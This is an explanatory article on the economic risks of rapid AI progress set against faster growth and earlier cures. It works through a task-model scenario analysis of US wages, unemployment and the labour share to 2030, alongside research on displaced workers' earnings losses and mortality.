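# Economic risks of rapid AI progress, weighed against faster growth and cures

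## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Artificial intelligence (AI) lets firms produce more with the same people and machines, and it may help laboratories find treatments sooner. It also takes over some workers' tasks or whole jobs, which economists call displacement. The economic debate over rapid AI progress is about how large these effects are, who bears them, and whether slower progress would leave people better or worse off.

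Most of the progress concerns general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI wrote most of the code at major AI companies and had made similar gains in fields such as biology, mathematics, finance and law. By November AI was surpassing human abilities in one domain after another, according to his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). AI can most directly do the tasks of jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices, together known as cognitive occupations.

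One side of the debate expects AI to put people out of work faster than they can adapt. For example, a 45-year-old insurance claims clerk could lose her job to software in the same year that every other insurer, and the banks and law firms where she might have looked next, automate the same work. New kinds of work may well appear, but she would need them soon. Amodei himself has warned that AI "is moving faster than all these previous technologies" (Fortune, 2026).

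The other side of the comparison is the cost of delay, meaning what people lose when a technology arrives later than it could have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. If AI brings cures forward, each year of delay adds more deaths of that kind. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that delay would hold back medicine and also keep billions of living people poorer than they need be. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, attacked efforts to slow AI's development for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth", according to Fortune (2026).

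A person can expect both the layoffs and the cures, as Amodei does, and still have to decide how fast to develop AI. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) finds views on jobs ranging from mass displacement of office workers within about a decade to a net gain in jobs.

### Measuring output, work and pay

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Divided by the population, it roughly measures average income, but it is a poor measure of health. A drug that gives a retired person ten more good years adds to GDP only what people spend on the drug and on that person's living expenses, so comparing fast and slow AI by GDP alone misses most of the value of a cure.

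Productivity is output per unit of input. It is commonly measured as labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour. Total factor productivity, the usual measure of technical progress, is output per combined unit of labour and capital, where capital means machines, buildings and software. The two can differ widely. In an example from Tawil, a shop replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to watch over them, and three people lose their jobs. If the shop serves as many customers as before, output per worker quadruples. But if each worker costs $200 a day and the kiosks together cost $400 a day, daily checkout spending falls only from $800 to $600, so output per combined unit of input rises by a third.

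Output per worker is the main driver of living standards in the long run, and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, points out that small changes in its growth rate have very large effects. This is because growth compounds. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* puts US growth at roughly 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. At that rate, an income of $50,000 grows to about $74,300 after 20 years; at 3 percent, it grows to about $90,300, or 22 percent more.

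A level effect is a one-time rise in income, after which growth continues at its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. The table starts from an income of $50,000 and compares a one-time gain of 10 percent with one extra percentage point of growth.

| Years from now | 2 percent growth | 2 percent growth after a one-time gain of 10 percent | 3 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
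| 5 | $55,200 | $60,700 | $58,000 |
| 20 | $74,300 | $81,700 | $90,300 |
| 50 | $134,600 | $148,000 | $219,200 |

The one-time gain is worth more for almost ten years, after which the higher growth rate produces a lead that keeps widening. Much of the disagreement over what AI is worth is about which of these two effects to expect. A few years of unusually fast growth cannot settle it, because a level effect that arrives gradually looks just like a growth effect while it is under way.

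The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job, and the labour force includes only people who are working or actively looking for work. In a town with 95 people working and 5 looking, unemployment is 5 percent. If two of the five give up looking, it falls to 3 out of 98, or 3.1 percent, though nobody has found a job. The rate doesn't change when someone moves from a well-paid job to a badly paid one. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) therefore advises governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share as well.

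The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay. The rest goes to the owners of capital. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 percent as the starting point for the United States. Total pay is the labour share multiplied by national income, so pay can fall while the economy grows. If income is 100 and the share is 60 percent, workers receive 60. If the share drops to 50 percent, income has to rise to 120 before workers as a group receive 60 again. The labour share also counts all pay together, so the salaries of a few highly paid engineers can keep it up while most wages fall.

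### Three kinds of economic harm

People who warn of economic damage from AI often mean different kinds of damage, and slower progress would help with some more than others.

Adjustment cost is what displaced workers lose in income, skills and health before they settle into other work. An insurance clerk might spend eight months without a job, run down her savings, and then start at a hospital's billing office for less than she used to earn. For some people the loss lasts a long time, but it comes from the move between jobs. If jobs disappear more slowly, fewer people are looking for work at the same time, and more of them can retrain or retire before their jobs go.

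What labour earns can fall permanently even if unemployment doesn't rise. The clerk might find a new job within a week and still be poorer for good, because software now does cheaply most of what she knows how to do and employers will pay less for the rest. The unemployment rate could stay at 5 percent throughout. A delay postpones this loss, which helps people near the end of their careers, but it can prevent the loss only if somebody uses the time to change who owns the capital or how governments tax and share its income.

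Anthropic similarly distinguishes a temporary shock to the labour market from a lasting restructuring. It recommends temporary support for the first and more permanent responses to the second. It also warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse by tying people's income more closely to employment when they may need income from elsewhere. At the start of a wave of layoffs, nobody can be sure which has begun, so a government may well choose the wrong remedy.

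The remaining kind of harm is instability in demand, finance or public budgets, and it can hurt people whose jobs AI doesn't affect. Laid-off workers spend less, so the shops and builders they bought from lose sales and may lay off staff too. Banks hold mortgages that laid-off borrowers may struggle to repay. Investors who lent money to build data centres may find that the profits come late or go to someone else. Governments that rely on wage taxes collect less while more people claim benefits. In principle, a large enough rise in output could cover these losses and the extra benefits, but the new income may go to people who spend little of it or to lightly taxed companies.

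### Two meanings of slowing AI

"Slowing AI" can mean slowing development, which delays more capable systems, or slowing adoption, which delays or taxes firms' use of existing systems. The difference matters a good deal to the economic analysis.

Slowing AI development delays every use of future systems, harmful or helpful. If next year's model could both replace accountants and design drugs, a year's delay would postpone both. It would not protect workers whom firms can already replace with today's models. Slowing is also different from stopping. Amodei wants AI companies to spend more time on safety between advances, mainly because of dangers other than job loss, but he calls a halt to development infeasible and undesirable.

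A government could slow adoption selectively, for example by taxing the replacement of call-centre staff but leaving hospitals and laboratories alone, so cures might be delayed only slightly. The restricted sectors would still produce less than they otherwise would, and the government would have trouble deciding which uses count as replacing workers. A firm that holds back alone also loses business to rivals that do not, which is why Anthropic says any rules slowing adoption must apply to all firms in a field. It says it would support such rules only if disruption outpaced the economy's ability to adapt.

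Firms often adopt new technology years after it becomes capable enough to use, so slower AI development may make little difference to layoffs for a while. If a government slows adoption while development continues, the gap between what firms do with AI and what they could do with it keeps growing. Lifting the restrictions all at once would then cause the sudden job losses they were meant to prevent.

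### Adding up gains and losses across people

Almost any change in the pace of AI would help some people and hurt others, so judging it requires a way to add up the gains and losses. Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, has said that new technology makes life better, but added, "Not always if that town loses a factory, but in general better." The meaning of "in general" here depends on how one adds up the gains and losses.

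The simplest method is to add up the gains and losses in money. Under the compensation test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks developed in 1939, a change counts as an improvement if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. Suppose eight people each earn $50,000, and AI cuts one person's income in half while raising the other seven incomes by 10 percent. That person loses $25,000, and the other seven gain $35,000 in total. The seven could cover the whole loss and still keep about $1,400 each, so the change passes the test.

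The weak point of the test is the word "could", because a change can pass without anyone paying the losers anything. An uncompensated loser is left with half an income, even though the total has gone up. Defenders of the test reply that if a society accepts every change that passes, most people will end up ahead over many changes, since the losers from one will often be winners from another. That reply is weaker when the same people lose repeatedly, or lose so much from a single change that later gains come too late for them.

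The other common method starts from diminishing marginal utility, the idea that each extra dollar adds less to a person's utility (how well off they are) the more dollars they already have. Economists often write utility as ln(income), the natural logarithm of income. Equal percentage changes in income then count equally, whether the person is rich or poor.

For the eight people above:

- The person who loses half an income changes by ln(0.5) = −0.693.
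- Each person who gains 10 percent changes by ln(1.1) = +0.095.
- Seven such gains come to +0.667, which is less than 0.693.

So one person losing half their income outweighs seven people each gaining 10 percent, and the change makes the group worse off even though it passed the compensation test. With an eighth winner, the gains would outweigh the loss. If the seven winners actually compensate the loser, the objection disappears, because seven people are somewhat richer and nobody is poorer.

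The logarithm is an assumption, and the number of winners needed to offset the loser depends on it. If a dollar is worth the same to everyone, five winners are enough. If the value of an extra dollar falls faster as income rises than the logarithm implies, as when utility equals −1/income, it takes eleven. Duration matters even more. A worker who loses half of her income for one year loses 0.693 once, while someone whose income is 10 percent higher for ten years gains 0.953 in all, if later years count as much as the first. Lasting gains can therefore outweigh brief losses fairly easily, but not permanent ones, which is one reason to keep adjustment costs separate from a lasting fall in pay. The formula also leaves out whatever people get from work besides money. Under it, a lawyer whose income drops from $400,000 to $200,000 suffers as much as a clerk whose income drops from $50,000 to $25,000,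 which many readers will find hard to accept.

To weigh layoffs against cures, economists also need a monetary value for avoiding deaths. The value of a statistical life is the amount people are willing to pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. The figure is not a price for any particular person's life, and few people facing certain death would name a sum. It also rises with income, so using each country's own figure gives a death in a poor country less weight than one in a rich country. Analysts can avoid that by using one figure for everyone, but that figure won't match what people in each country say they would pay.

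With these round numbers, avoiding one death is worth as much in dollars as the wages lost by 400 workers who each earn $25,000 less for a year. But the $10 million value of avoiding a death comes from many people giving up $100 each, which they would hardly notice, while each worker loses half of a $50,000 income. If everyone starts at $50,000 and utility is logarithmic, the losses of about 290 such workers equal the value of avoiding one death.

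## How the same automation raises output and displaces workers

When a machine can do a task more cheaply than a person, a firm will usually switch to the machine, which both raises output and displaces the worker. Economists describe this with a task model, in which the economy consists of many tasks and firms assign each one to labour or capital, whichever is cheaper.

### How firms assign tasks

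Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $40 an hour and she checks two claims an hour, so each claim costs $20. Software that costs $30 an hour to run and checks one claim an hour costs $30 a claim, so the insurer keeps the clerk. If a new version checks ten claims an hour, the cost falls to $3 a claim and the insurer switches. Software could replace her even if it were slower than she is. A program that took ten hours to check a claim but cost 50 cents an hour to run would cost $5 a claim.

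At 100,000 claims a year, switching to software that costs $3 a claim takes $2 million in pay from the clerks and saves the insurer $1.7 million. That saving is the productivity gain. It goes to customers as lower premiums or to the insurer's owners as higher profits, and they can spend it on something else. Some of that spending pays for work that people still do, which raises demand for labour elsewhere.

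If the software cost $19 a claim, the insurer would still switch and the clerks would still lose the whole $2 million, but the saving would be only $100,000. That would leave almost no new spending to offset the clerks' loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call such technologies "so-so" and argue that workers have more to fear from them than from brilliant ones. In their framework, automation always lowers the labour share, and it can lower total demand for labour even while productivity rises.

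AI can also help a worker without replacing her, which economists call augmentation. If an AI assistant lets the clerk check three claims an hour, each claim costs about $13 of her time and she still does the work. But the insurer now needs fewer clerks unless it has 50% more claims to check.

New tasks for workers offset some of the displacement from automation by raising both the labour share and the demand for labour. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive guide, gives the example of a nurse who checks how well an AI system sorts patients by urgency, a job that nobody had before such systems existed. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this offset has weakened in the United States, where new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 but appeared at about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017.

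### A task model of the US economy to 2030

Korinek and colleagues built a task model of the whole US economy for *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026. The five economists work at or with Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in what people believe AI can do. Some of the model's starting values come from Claude usage data. Outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

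The model divides workers into two groups. In the first, 62.4 percent of workers have cognitive occupations, the only ones whose tasks AI affects. The rest work in all other occupations, such as construction, cooking and driving. The split is coarse, since it puts nurses in the cognitive group, for example, while Anthropic's guide lists nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into.

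Five inputs describe AI in each scenario:

- **Reach** is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, weighted by what workers earn for them. It starts at 14 percent in mid-2026.
- **Diffusion** is how often people use AI for those tasks. If AI can check claims but insurers use it on one claim in ten, diffusion for that task is 10 percent, which is also the starting value for the economy. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, but mostly on few tasks.
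- **The gain per task** is the fall in cost when AI does the task or helps with it, in natural logarithms. A gain of 0.45 means that the same money buys 57 percent more of the work.
- **The automation share** is the part of AI's work that it does without a worker. The rest is augmentation.
- **The new-task ratio** is how many new tasks for people appear for each task that AI automates.

Under the starting values, AI does or helps with 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026 (14 percent × 10 percent). The scenarios diverge from there.

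| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work with AI (reach × diffusion) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain per task, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

These are assumptions, some with a basis in data, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The modest new-task ratio matches the record since 1987, and an automation share of 50 percent is close to the share in ordinary chats with Claude. The gains start from 0.30 to 0.45 in mid-2026, which is in line with field trials but far below the 1.6, roughly a fivefold gain, that Anthropic researchers estimated from conversations with Claude.

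Korinek and colleagues also assume in their model that when the price of a task falls by 10 percent, firms buy only about 5 percent more of it, because a cheap contract review is of limited use without the negotiation and building work that go with it. Half of the labour saved by augmentation therefore goes into doing more of the same task, and the other half is no longer needed there. Published estimates of how much demand rises when a task gets cheaper vary widely, and some are large enough that the task would need more workers.

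### The substantial scenario, step by step

In the substantial scenario, AI handles 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the economy's work, with a gain of 0.45 on each piece, so the task gain is 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.054. Workers did these tasks before AI, and labour accounts for 60 percent of all costs, so total factor productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.054 = 0.032, or 3.2 percent. This figure doesn't depend on whether AI replaces workers or assists them, because the cost saving is the same.

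The gain has to go to someone, either as higher wages or as a higher return to the owners of capital:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the price of capital = 0.6 × 0.054

The price of capital here means what a firm pays to use a machine for a year. If it stayed the same, wages would get the whole gain and rise by 0.054 in logarithms, or 5.5 percent. But automation needs computers, and firms bid up their price. Korinek and colleagues estimate the rise from the extra demand for capital, divided by how strongly buyers and suppliers respond to the price:

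- A larger economy needs more capital of every kind, which adds 0.054 to demand.
- AI automates 0.12 × 0.75 = 0.09 of all work. After subtracting new tasks, and the spending that shifts back towards human work as automated work gets cheaper, this adds (0.75 − 0.5 × 0.45) × 0.09 ÷ 0.4 = 0.118.
- Together these make 0.172. Dividing by 3.83 (3 for the response of suppliers and 0.83 for that of buyers) gives a price rise of 0.045, or 4.6 percent.

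More than half of the productivity gain of 0.032 therefore goes to capital (0.4 × 0.045 = 0.018). Dividing the remaining 0.014 by labour's 60 percent share gives a wage increase of about 2.4 percent. Without the approximations, the increase is 1.9 percent.

GDP rises by 8.3 percent in this scenario, far more than productivity does. Most of the difference comes from investment, which leaves the capital stock 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI. People have to save or lend the money to buy that equipment and to replace it when it wears out, so the rise in GDP overstates how much better off they are.

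The same formulas show that the average worker is worse off with a so-so technology, an AI barely good enough to replace people, than with one that is much better at the work. If AI takes over the same number of tasks as in the substantial scenario, but the gain on each is 0.10 instead of 0.45, productivity rises by only 0.7 percent. Firms still need nearly as many machines, so the price of capital rises almost as much as before, and the average wage ends up about 1.7 percent lower than without AI. GDP still grows by around 6 percent, nearly all of it from the extra capital.

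### From lost tasks to lost jobs

In the arithmetic so far, everyone who leaves a cognitive job finds other work at once. In their full model, Korinek and colleagues add wages that adjust slowly and job searches that take time.

When firms need fewer cognitive workers, they would still keep everyone if pay fell far enough. In the model, pay falls only halfway to that level in a year, so firms have more staff than they want at the going wage. They first stop replacing workers who quit, normally about 0.63 percent of cognitive workers a month, and then lay off any remaining surplus.

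Laid-off workers look for jobs in both groups, but a claims clerk has a poor chance of getting work as an electrician. In US survey data from 2010 to 2019, about one in seven unemployed people who found a job changed group. To match that, the model treats a search outside a person's own group as 17 percent as effective as one inside it. The substantial scenario lowers the figure to 8 percent and the extreme one to 4 percent. There is some support for a lower figure, since managers and professionals switch groups much less often than sales and office staff, and many people searching at once for jobs that don't exist yet would presumably do worse still. But AI has not displaced enough people for anyone to measure this.

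Employers outside the cognitive occupations also need time to expand. Each month they advertise a fraction of the extra jobs they want to fill: a tenth in the modest scenario, a quarter in the substantial one and half in the extreme one. This faster hiring makes the extreme scenario the most favourable to workers in this respect.

Anthropic illustrates the result with figures that match the substantial scenario. Out of every 1,000 workers, 622 have cognitive jobs in 2026. By 2030, 25 of them have lost those jobs, of whom 18 have moved to other occupations and 7 still need to.

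### Results for 2030

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
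| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

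Most of the wage figures compare pay in 2030 with what it would have been without AI, had it kept rising by about 1.7 percent a year. In the substantial scenario, cognitive workers' wages are 0.3 percent below that baseline but still higher than in 2026. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers who keep their jobs earn slightly less in 2030 than in mid-2026.

The modest scenario amounts to about ten extra months of ordinary growth. In the substantial scenario, growth is 5.4 percent, higher than in the best year of the dot-com boom (4.7 percent in 1999), and the labour share falls almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. Unemployment stays low by historical standards in that scenario, but in the extreme one it passes the annual peak of just under 10 percent that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

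In the extreme scenario, workers as a group gain almost nothing from growth. GDP rises by 32 percent, but labour's share of it falls from about 60 to 45 percent, so total pay barely changes. Total pay rises more in the substantial scenario, even though GDP rises only a quarter as much. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers' total pay is 31 percent lower than it would be without AI, and other workers together gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose. The extra GDP is almost three times the cognitive workers' loss, so it could in principle pay for compensating them.

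The wage gains outside cognitive work come from demand for labour. If AI speeds up designs and permits, builders can start more projects, and they need more construction workers than the labour market can quickly supply. These gains depend on AI not automating physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why their analysis stops at 2030.

The three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so small effects on employment in 2026 are consistent with any of them. Korinek told Axios for *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* that the next year or two would show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains were growing. The starting labour share is also uncertain. Axios reported a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026, though probably on a different measure from the model's.

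Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about AI's abilities and use, not about GDP or unemployment, and ran the model on their answers. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher and unemployment at 4.6 percent. Some answers are hard to reconcile. The median cognitive worker's answers implied that AI could do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030, but only the work in 27 percent of that person's own working hours.

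### What happens if capital is scarce

The average wage depends heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that when the price of capital rises by 1 percent, the capital stock grows by 3 percent, a supply elasticity of 3. They concede that five years of saving at historical rates would produce less capital than this, but argue that automated office work mostly needs computing equipment, which investors anywhere can finance and builders can install in a year or two.

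With an elasticity of 1, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent below the path without AI instead of 9.7 percent above it. GDP is still 21.3 percent higher, but the labour share drops to 41.2 percent. In the substantial scenario, the average wage is 1.6 percent below the path instead of 2.1 percent above it. According to the first-order formulas, the average wage in that scenario would equal its level without AI at an elasticity of about 1.3.

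*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) similarly finds that when the amount of capital is fixed, automation lowers employment and may lower wages. If firms could instead get any amount of capital at an unchanged price, the average wage would be 5.6 percent higher in the substantial scenario and 30.1 percent higher in the extreme scenario. In that case, even so-so automation could not lower the average wage, although cognitive workers could still lose while they moved between jobs. Capital is easier to add over decades than over four years, so the risk to the average wage in this model is greatest early on.

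Opposition to data centres, which Axios lists among the scenarios' omissions, could therefore hurt workers if firms kept automating just as much with scarcer and more expensive equipment. It could also protect some jobs by making automation too expensive. The test doesn't show which effect would be larger, because it holds the amount of automation fixed.

### Whether workers lose pay or jobs

The other test varies how slowly pay for cognitive work adjusts. The table gives results for the extreme scenario. With a rigidity of 0, pay falls immediately to the level at which firms will keep everyone. With a rigidity of 0.9, only a tenth of the gap to that level closes each year.

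| Extreme scenario in 2030 | Rigidity 0 | 0.5 (standard) | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +36.6% | +32.4% | +30.5% | +29.2% |

If pay is fully flexible, total unemployment is lower than it would be without AI, but cognitive workers lose two fifths of their pay. If pay hardly falls, people who keep their jobs lose little, but almost a quarter of cognitive workers are out of work.

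Economists have no agreed value for this rigidity. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, which suggests a value of about 0.9, but pay for new hires follows productivity closely. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 because a shock this large and visible would probably make wages more flexible, as in 2009 and 2020, when pay cuts became common. The extreme scenario's headline unemployment rate of 11.9 percent depends a good deal on that judgement.

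### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the possibility that layoffs reduce spending and so cause further layoffs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, objects that it calculates GDP purely from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it. The model also omits recessions, financial crises, government responses and catastrophes caused by AI, as well as data centre construction, which would increase demand for a time.

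The figures also largely omit individual losses. In the model, everyone within a group earns the same wage, and a worker who changes groups earns the new group's wage from the first day. In the extreme scenario, a programmer who becomes an electrician would earn about 50% more than one who stayed in cognitive work. Real career changers start without the experience that such wages reward, so the figures understate their losses from displacement.

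Growth in the model could be too low for a different reason. On each date, research spending is the same share of GDP with or without AI, so AI speeds up discovery only by making the economy larger. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is just 0.6 percent higher in 2030 than without AI. Almost all of the extra growth is therefore a one-time rise in the level of output, spread over a few years. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound, because discoveries in the model never make AI better at automating work. Some economists, however, doubt that growth will reach double digits in the next decade.

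Several of the economists who read the draft raised objections that Anthropic lists as unresolved. Some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Some also questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink at all. For example, law firms could hire more lawyers if cheaper legal advice led people to buy much more of it and AI mostly assisted lawyers instead of replacing them. Korinek and colleagues rule this out for cognitive work as a whole by assuming that demand for a task rises only a little when its price falls, which is among the least certain assumptions in the model.

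## Why the speed of change matters to displaced workers

A given number of job losses does more harm when they come within a few years than when they are spread over a generation, because when many people look for work at once, they search longer and settle for worse jobs.

An insurance clerk who loses her job to software can look for work at hospitals, schools or building firms. These employers can take on only so many people a year, because they need customers, premises and experienced staff to train newcomers. Much of what she knows, such as how to spot a doubtful claim, is of little use outside insurance. She could retrain, but a bank is unlikely to lend her two years of living expenses against a wage she doesn't yet earn, so she may have to take the first job she finds. She has a fair chance at the few good openings if she is the only clerk in town looking, but if 500 others are looking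 too, employers can choose among them and offer less.

### A hypothetical backlog

Suppose 10 million workers must change occupations, and the rest of the economy can absorb 1 million of them a year. These are round numbers for illustration, not a forecast.

If 10 million workers are displaced over ten years, 1 million lose their jobs each year and 1 million find new ones, so no backlog forms. If the same number are displaced over four years, 2.5 million lose their jobs each year and only 1 million find new ones, so the backlog grows by 1.5 million a year.

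| End of year | People waiting, displacement over ten years | People waiting, displacement over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 million |
| 2 | 0 | 3 million |
| 4 | 0 | 6 million |
| 6 | 0 | 4 million |
| 8 | 0 | 2 million |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

On both schedules, all 10 million workers have new occupations after ten years. But on the faster one, they wait a combined 30 million person-years (half of 10 years × 6 million people), or an average of three years each. If employers hire people in the order in which they lost their jobs, the last ones wait six years. Each year added to the displacement period cuts the combined wait by 5 million person-years, but extending the period beyond ten years doesn't reduce the wait any further.

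The faster schedule also adds nothing to output in this example, because under either schedule people or machines do all the old work and the same number of people are in new jobs at any given date. Firms save on wages sooner, but workers lose the same amount in pay.

That result depends on the fixed limit of 1 million. If firms and their customers spend the savings on things that people make, openings will increase, and 2.5 million a year would be enough to leave no backlog even on the four-year schedule. The limit could also fall, for instance if people's skills fade while they wait. The backlog therefore depends largely on whether faster AI progress would create openings as quickly as it removes jobs.

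### Earnings after mass layoffs

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) used quarterly earnings records for 5 percent of Pennsylvania's workforce from 1974 to 1986. The researchers identified workers who had been at one firm since at least 1974 and left it between 1980 and 1986. They counted a departure as part of a mass layoff if the firm's employment had fallen more than 30 percent below its peak in the late 1970s. They used the earnings of workers who kept their jobs to estimate what the others would have earned had they stayed.

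Displaced workers' earnings began to fall about three years before they were laid off. Six years after the layoff, they still earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25 percent of their former earnings, and their earnings had hardly improved since the third year. The sample leaves out anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages, so it misses the longest spells of unemployment.

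Displaced workers who changed the type of work they did lost more. Manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job earned 18 to 20 percent less than expected, while those who left manufacturing earned 38 percent less. This fits the idea that skills are tied to a line of work, although the people who had to leave may have had weaker prospects anyway.

Jacobson and colleagues (1993) report that losses depended only slightly on workers' age and sex, and more on their former industry and local labour market. Unemployment in 1982 and 1983 averaged 13.5 percent in Pittsburgh and 8.5 percent in Philadelphia, and displaced workers in Pittsburgh lost $700 a quarter more in the long term than those in Philadelphia. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that long-term losses would have been about 30 percent smaller if Pennsylvania's whole labour market had been as strong as Philadelphia's.

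The state of the national labour market seems to matter even more. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years at a firm before a mass layoff. They added up each man's losses over 20 years, discounting later years at 5 percent a year. The losses averaged 1.4 years of former earnings for men who lost their jobs when unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years when it was above 8 percent. For someone who had earned $50,000 a year, those losses come to $70,000 and $140,000.

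These comparisons suggest that roughly a third to a half of the loss in a bad labour market comes from the market being bad, and slower displacement could prevent that part. The rest would follow a layoff at almost any speed. But recessions are an imperfect stand-in for rapid automation. In a recession most employers cut back at once, whereas automation could leave some of them richer and keen to hire. Unemployment in the year of the layoff also explains only about a fifth of the variation between layoff years in men's losses by the third year. On the other hand, the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues has unemployment at 11.9 percent, which is higher than in any of the years these men were laid off.

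Losing 10 million jobs over several years could cause more hardship than ordinary layoffs do, even though US employers lay off about 9 million people every quarter. Davis and von Wachter think that many, perhaps most, of the people laid off each quarter suffer little hardship. They often return quickly to similar work. The people in the backlog example can't, and people who have held one job for years may also find it hard. Even in 1983, near the end of a severe downturn, only about 5 percent of the long-serving men at larger firms lost their jobs in mass layoffs.

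### Deaths after job loss

Job loss can also shorten lives. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched Pennsylvania earnings records to death records up to 2006. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after a mass layoff was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. If 3 in 1,000 such men would normally have died that year, 4.5 to 6 died instead. Twenty years later, their death rate was still 10 to 15 percent higher than expected. If that increase never faded, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life. The effect was small for men who lost their jobs near retirement age.

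Firms might lay off their least healthy workers first, which would produce the same pattern. To check, Sullivan and von Wachter looked at everyone in shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, and got consistent results.

They also estimate that the lasting fall in average earnings could explain 50 to 75 percent of the long-run rise in deaths. If lower earnings are the cause, slower change would save some lives by reducing the earnings losses. The Pennsylvania data can't show this directly, since all the layoffs came from one state in a few bad years.

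Results from Europe, where people rarely lose health insurance along with their jobs, are mixed. Researchers found somewhat higher mortality in Norway, higher mortality for up to four years in Sweden, and no effect in Finland. In the Netherlands, according to *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*, the sudden closure of a firm raised older male workers' chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points.

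At the Pennsylvania rate, a million men laid off at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 million years of life. That rate is probably too high for a typical layoff, but fast displacement can still shorten lives as well as reduce incomes, and the lost years count against those that earlier cures would save.

### Regions exposed to Chinese imports

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3.1 percent in 1991 to 17.6 percent in 2015. Most economists expected workers in, say, American furniture towns to move to other industries and regions, which would have spread the losses thinly. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) compared US local labour markets that faced more of this competition with those that faced less, and found that few people had moved.

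The surge levelled off around 2010, but the exposed areas still had lower employment rates and income per head in 2019. For every 100 manufacturing jobs that an area lost, the number of people in work fell by about 86, after allowing for changes in population. Government benefits replaced very little of the lost income. Areas with few college graduates or a narrow range of industries did worst.

AEI objects that many readers have misunderstood this research, which compares some areas with others and does not measure the effect on the whole country. Autor and colleagues make the same distinction and cite estimates that the United States as a whole gained slightly from trade with China.

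*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau records that follow individuals from 2000 to 2019 to separate what happened to the exposed areas from what happened to their workers. After 2010, these areas gained more jobs than they had lost, mostly in lower-paying industries such as retail and hospitality. But the new jobs went largely to young adults and immigrants. The share of adults in work still fell because the areas' population also grew.

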